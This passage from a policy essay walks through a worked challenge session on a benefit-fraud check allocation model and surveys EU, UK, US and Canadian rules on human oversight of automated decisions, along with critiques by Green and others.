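### A challenge session

Suppose the agency with districts A and B has 5,000 checks to make next year. Its simulation predicts that a check in A will recover four times as much as one in B, and the head of compliance wants to make them all in A. Before approving this, the chief analyst calls a two-hour meeting with the head of compliance, the model's analyst, an assurer from another department and an inspector who has worked in both districts. The assurer sends questions three days ahead so that the model's analyst can bring documents instead of relying on memory.

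| Question | Document | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agency decide with this figure? | Specification | Where to make 5,000 checks |
| What does the model count as the yield of a check? | Technical guide | Recorded overpayments divided by all claimants |
| How does it treat people nobody has checked? | Assumptions log | No entry; the code treats them as correctly paid |
| How many claims did inspectors check? | Inspection register | 4,000 in A and 1,000 in B |
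| How did they choose them? | Inspection manual | "Local judgement" |
| Has anyone compared past predictions with results? | Evaluation file | Empty |

The fourth answer shows that the model has been measuring where inspectors went, because both districts have a rate of 5% when the assurer divides by checks instead of claimants.

The analyst still disagrees, and her objection is reasonable, because tip-offs could have inflated the rate in B. The inspector remembers some tip-offs but can't say how many. No document can settle this, so the group agrees to check 400 claims in each district, drawn at random by computer. The same inspectors will work in both districts, in case one team is stricter than another.

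The assurer makes everyone agree in advance what the results will mean. If the plausible range for the ratio between the districts includes one but not four, the agency will drop the claim. If it includes four but not one, the head of compliance can go ahead with his checks in A. Otherwise, the group will meet again, either to sample more claims or to plan around a smaller difference.

Six weeks later the inspectors have found 21 overpayments in A and 18 in B. That makes A's rate 1.2 times B's, with a 95% range from about 0.6 to 2.2, so a ratio of four is not plausible. The districts may still differ somewhat, and it would take a larger sample to find out, but the head of compliance no longer has a reason to abandon B.

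The checks came out of the 5,000, so they added no cost. They found 39 overpayments in 800 claims, almost the same rate as in the inspectors' ordinary checks. The approver then records the decision.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | "A check in A yields four times as much as one in B": withdrawn |
| Decision | Split the remaining 4,200 checks equally, with 200 in each district chosen at random |
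| Disagreement | The head of compliance expects longer journeys to make checks in B dearer, and will report the cost per check by June |
| Other uses | The fraud model that flags claims for caseworkers learned from the same records; its owner must correct it before further use |
| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if the random checks diverge |

The fourth line may matter most, because it extends the correction from the simulation to the flags on individual claimants.

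Agencies have both succeeded and failed at the fifth question. The National Audit Office describes how the UK's tax authority used a sample of 4,000 claimants to estimate error and fraud in tax credits at between 4.5% and 5.5% for 2019–20. The range did not allow for mistakes by the people who checked the claims. In a scheme that subsidised low-carbon heating, the business department accepted a regulator's estimate of overpayments without reviewing it. The department did not know about weaknesses in how the regulator had selected its audit sample, and could not reliably say how much it had overpaid.

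The invented session is easier than most because a single division exposes the mistake and the actual outcome is known in six weeks. For a poverty estimate, the group might end with two defensible figures and no test to choose between them. It could still record both figures and the assumption on which they differ.

### Delay, and challenge as a weapon

Officials often object that checking a model this way takes too long. The six-week delay in the example does little harm, because the agency can keep checking both districts while it waits. In an epidemic, the same delay could make the answer useless. As with a caseworker's checks, the expected benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks.

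British and American guidance both allow less than full checks in an emergency. The AQuA Book allows a shorter process for urgent analysis. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes need a model before anyone has validated it, and suggests limiting its use, watching it more closely and telling people what it can't do. A department can also start by challenging the assumption that would do the most harm if wrong, which might take an afternoon. On the West Coast line, a proper explanation in July 2012 would have delayed the award, but the lack of one contributed to its cancellation.

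The more worrying objection is that officials can use challenge to bury results they dislike. They can keep asking for further reviews until it is too late to affect the decision. They can also bury results through fair criticism, by sending only the unwelcome ones for review. Suppose a minister receives 20 estimates, ten welcome and ten unwelcome, and three in each group contain a serious mistake. She sends only the unwelcome ones for review, and the reviewers correctly reject the three bad ones. She is left with ten welcome estimates and seven unwelcome ones, so the evidence as a whole is more misleading than before, even though every correction was right.

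Departments can make this harder by choosing which models to review according to the size of the risk, before anyone knows the results. They can also require critics to say roughly how much a flaw would change the answer and what evidence would satisfy them, and set a deadline. If no one has produced a better estimate by then, the original should go forward with the objection printed beside it. Under such a rule, Rachel Reeves would have had to supply an employment estimate or let the 250,000 figure stand for the time being.

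None of these rules would restrain a minister who controls both the model and its reviewers. That is the strongest argument for publication, because an opposition party, a newspaper or a rival economist can keep challenging the model after the department has stopped.

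## What laws on human oversight require and whether they work

Officials can ignore a manual such as the AQuA Book without breaking the law, but several governments have put rules on automated decisions into statutes or binding directives. Most of these rules rely on a person to oversee the system or review its output, and nearly all of them concern advice about individual cases.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

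Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that scores benefit claims. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider (the company or public body that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

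Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's experiment followed an aid they knew could be wrong. Later experiments with warnings had mixed results, so the requirement may do some good. But a provider might try to meet it with only a paragraph in the instructions.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But national or EU law can waive the second check for the police and for border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

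The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. "Support" could include enough time to open a file, but the article sets no limit on caseloads and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A caseworker might have all the training and authority the law requires but only have time to check 12 of the 40 flags they receive each day.

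In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object to how the law divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer sets the deadlines and targets that encourage it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

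Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector using only a checklist would check whether the screen has an override button, and would approve an agency whose staff never press it. An experimenter would plant wrong recommendations and count how many the caseworkers override.

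### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The rules were due to apply to many public systems in August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, policing, migration, courts, education and employment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

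Systems on the market before the cut-off are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). A benefits agency that already has a fraud model could therefore use it for nearly four more years without meeting Article 14, although data protection law would still apply.

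Annex III covers only specific uses within each area. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot take a system out of Annex III's scope simply by adding a human reviewer. In the guidelines' examples, software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a case handler investigates every flag, because a flag alone can delay or suspend a claim.

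The exemptions take less account of automation bias. Providers can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, and the examples in the Commission's draft guidelines include software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission reasons that the official must review the relevant information in the reports anyway. But the official probably has the software because reading the reports takes too long, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models often make research findings sound broader than they are. The same guidelines class lie detectors at borders as high-risk partly because officials with the final say may rely on them too much, which is also a reason for concern about the medical summaries.

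### When a reviewer takes safeguards away

In Britain, special safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* explains that the decision must also be about a person and have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force in February 2026.

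The older British rules banned such decisions, with some exceptions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

This gives agencies an odd incentive to have staff approve a model's decisions. A claimant refused by a fraud model alone gets the special safeguards, but he loses them if a caseworker approves the refusal and her involvement counts as meaningful. He may still have an ordinary right of appeal. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Official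 A, who accepted all 100 of the model's recommendations in the first section's example, could have had that authority and never used it. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations have implemented meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The EU's highest court addressed this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the score, and a bank formally decided on the loan. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A person's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't automatically remove the safeguards. The judgment does not bind British courts, but it sets a better test, which is how much the output influenced the result.

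### Four sets of rules

The American federal rules come from OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and offer a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

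Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. Departments can fully automate decisions at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The table shows the original scheme.

| | Who must review | Training and authority | Does anyone have to measure reviewers' performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
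| EU AI Act | People whom the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Competence, training, support and the power to override | No explicit duty; deployers monitor the system |
| UK data protection law | Someone who intervenes if a person asks, after a significant and solely automated decision | The draft guidance expects authority to change the outcome | No explicit duty |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Staff responsible for a high-impact system | Suitable training and oversight | Agencies must assess operators, but no error rate is set |
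| Canada's directive | An official who makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Training courses at level III, repeated at level IV | No explicit duty; departments monitor outcomes |

The American rules come closest to requiring a measurement, because an agency could include its staff in the tests it runs before deployment. But it could also test the model alone and then send its staff on a course. Compliance has also been patchy, judging by the gaps Brookings found in the federal inventory.

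### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the loan and bail experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise officials' discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. All assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they can't, because people struggle to judge how good the advice is and to tell when to reject it.

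He thinks these policies can do harm as well as fail, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 100 honest claimants, and reviewers reverse 15 of those refusals. The minister can truthfully tell Parliament that a person reviews every refusal, although 85 claimants still lose their money. Without the reviewers, the minister would have to defend the model. If a claimant complains, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the supplier can point out that its product only gives advice.

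Green uses the American case *State v. Loomis* to illustrate this. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a commercial risk score whose calculation the company kept secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the judges received written warnings about its limits. The court relied on judges to give the right weight to a score without being able to inspect how it was calculated.

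Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. For a fraud model, the agency could have some caseworkers decide a set of closed claims with the model's advice and others decide the same claims without it, then publish how many honest claimants each group refused. If the caseworkers who had the advice did no better than the model alone, the agency could not present them as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

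This demand is reasonable for a new system, but applying it only to algorithms would be unfair. Few agencies have shown that their caseworkers make good decisions without a model, and banning an imperfect model can leave claimants with something worse. Evidence from some real offices is also less bleak than evidence from the laboratory. The child-abuse screeners whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied were less likely to follow the faulty scores. A successful trial before launch doesn't show how staff will behave three years later, so Spatola wants agencies to keep testing whether staff can detect failures after long exposure to a system.

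### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

Catching the model's errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several others, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and giving them someone to hold accountable. A law requiring human oversight could be worth keeping for these reasons even if the overseers fail to catch errors.

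A claimant may want a hearing even if hearings don't reduce errors. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give people on welfare a chance to be heard before stopping their payments, partly because many could not put their case well in writing. A caseworker could have listened to the people whose incomes were miscalculated under Robodebt.

Discretion lets officials handle cases the rules did not anticipate, such as a claimant who missed an interview because her child was in hospital. It also lets them act on prejudice, as Kentucky's bail decisions suggest.

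The argument from responsibility is weaker when the official has little control over the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A caseworker with five minutes for each flag can take the blame for a wrong refusal, but blaming her won't change the model or the time limit.

These replies support giving claimants access to a person with time to listen and the power to change the decision. They do not support using a reviewer who approves flags without meeting the claimant, because she provides neither a hearing nor much control over the result. An agency could address both Green's objection and these replies by testing the model and its reviewers for accuracy and offering a proper appeal.

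### Why most policy simulations fall outside

Policy simulations rarely trigger these rules, because they don't make a decision about a particular person. In Britain, the data protection rules would not cover a minister's decision to cut a benefit after seeing a poverty estimate, because that decision isn't about an identified claimant. Canada's directive similarly concerns administrative decisions about the people a department deals with.

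An ordinary microsimulation may not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission points out that the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not all software or all automated decision-making. A program that applies written benefit rules probably does not infer in this sense. Robodebt's averaging did not either, so even a system that takes money from individuals can fall outside the Act if its arithmetic is simple enough.

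A simulated population built from a language model is clearly AI, but not necessarily high-risk. In the Commission's examples, simulations of how customers would react to new prices and simulations that insurers use to design products are not high-risk, because neither assesses an individual. Software that forecasts how a wildfire might spread is also outside the emergency-services category, but it becomes high-risk if it also recommends where to send firefighters. By the same logic, an AI version of New York's fire models would probably be high-risk if it sent engines to a fire, but not if it advised the mayor which fire companies to close, even though the closures could affect far more people.

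M-25-21 comes closest to covering policy simulations, because it also applies to decisions that significantly affect human health and safety. An agency that used simulated citizens as the principal basis for a safety regulation might have to follow it. But agencies can avoid the "principal basis" test as easily here as elsewhere, and a conventional model without AI would be exempt.

### An Alzheimer's drug and a locked spreadsheet

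Older legal duties do cover policy simulations. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and explain their final decision, so a simulation used to justify a regulation already gets something like the public review that Green proposes for algorithms. Courts usually defer to an agency on technical questions, but can reject a rule if its model bears no rational relationship to the conditions it is supposed to represent. EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts. British ministers must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. British public bodies must have due regard to the effects on equality and, when they consult, must give people enough information to respond intelligently.

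A drug company used that last duty to challenge a model. In 2006 the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advised the health service on which treatments were worth their cost, restricted the Alzheimer's drug donepezil to people with moderate disease. NICE relied on a spreadsheet that estimated costs and benefits for patients as a group, so the case was much closer to a policy simulation than to a decision about one patient. NICE let the companies read the spreadsheet but would not give them a version they could run.

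In *R (Eisai) v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release a working version of its model, because the model was central to the decision. Eisai, the drug's manufacturer, had argued that it could not test the model without changing the inputs. A reader can see, for example, that a model assumes a drug delays full-time care by two months, but has to run the model to find out how much the cost would fall if the delay were three months. NICE had replied that the process was already open enough and that releasing a working model would take extra time.

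The court did not decide whether the model was right, and NICE did not recommend the drug for mild disease until 2011, after a new review. But the ruling gave outsiders the means to challenge the model. The firefighters' union in New York had lacked the technical resources to do this effectively. The ruling would be harder to apply to a simulated population. A ministry could publish its personas and prompts, but if the supplier kept the language model secret or withdrew it, nobody else could repeat the result. A ministry also could not satisfy a duty to consult the public by asking simulated respondents, because the purpose of consultation is to let the people affected influence the decision.

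### Budgets and Acts of Parliament

These duties are weakest for the biggest decisions. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament because ministers relied on a bad model, and US public-comment rules do not apply to Congress. A simulation behind a regulation is therefore easier to challenge in court than one behind a budget, even if the budget affects many more people.

Ministers can also limit what they consult on. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in *R (Clifford) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* that DWP had consulted unlawfully on an earlier plan to tighten its test of who is fit for work. The department had presented the plan as helping people into jobs, without properly explaining that many would lose money or that savings were a main reason for it. Two months later DWP opened a consultation on its next reforms and said it was not seeking views on some measures,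 including the new PIP rule, one of the changes behind its first poverty estimate. Ministers dropped the rule from the Bill only when they faced a rebellion by their own MPs.
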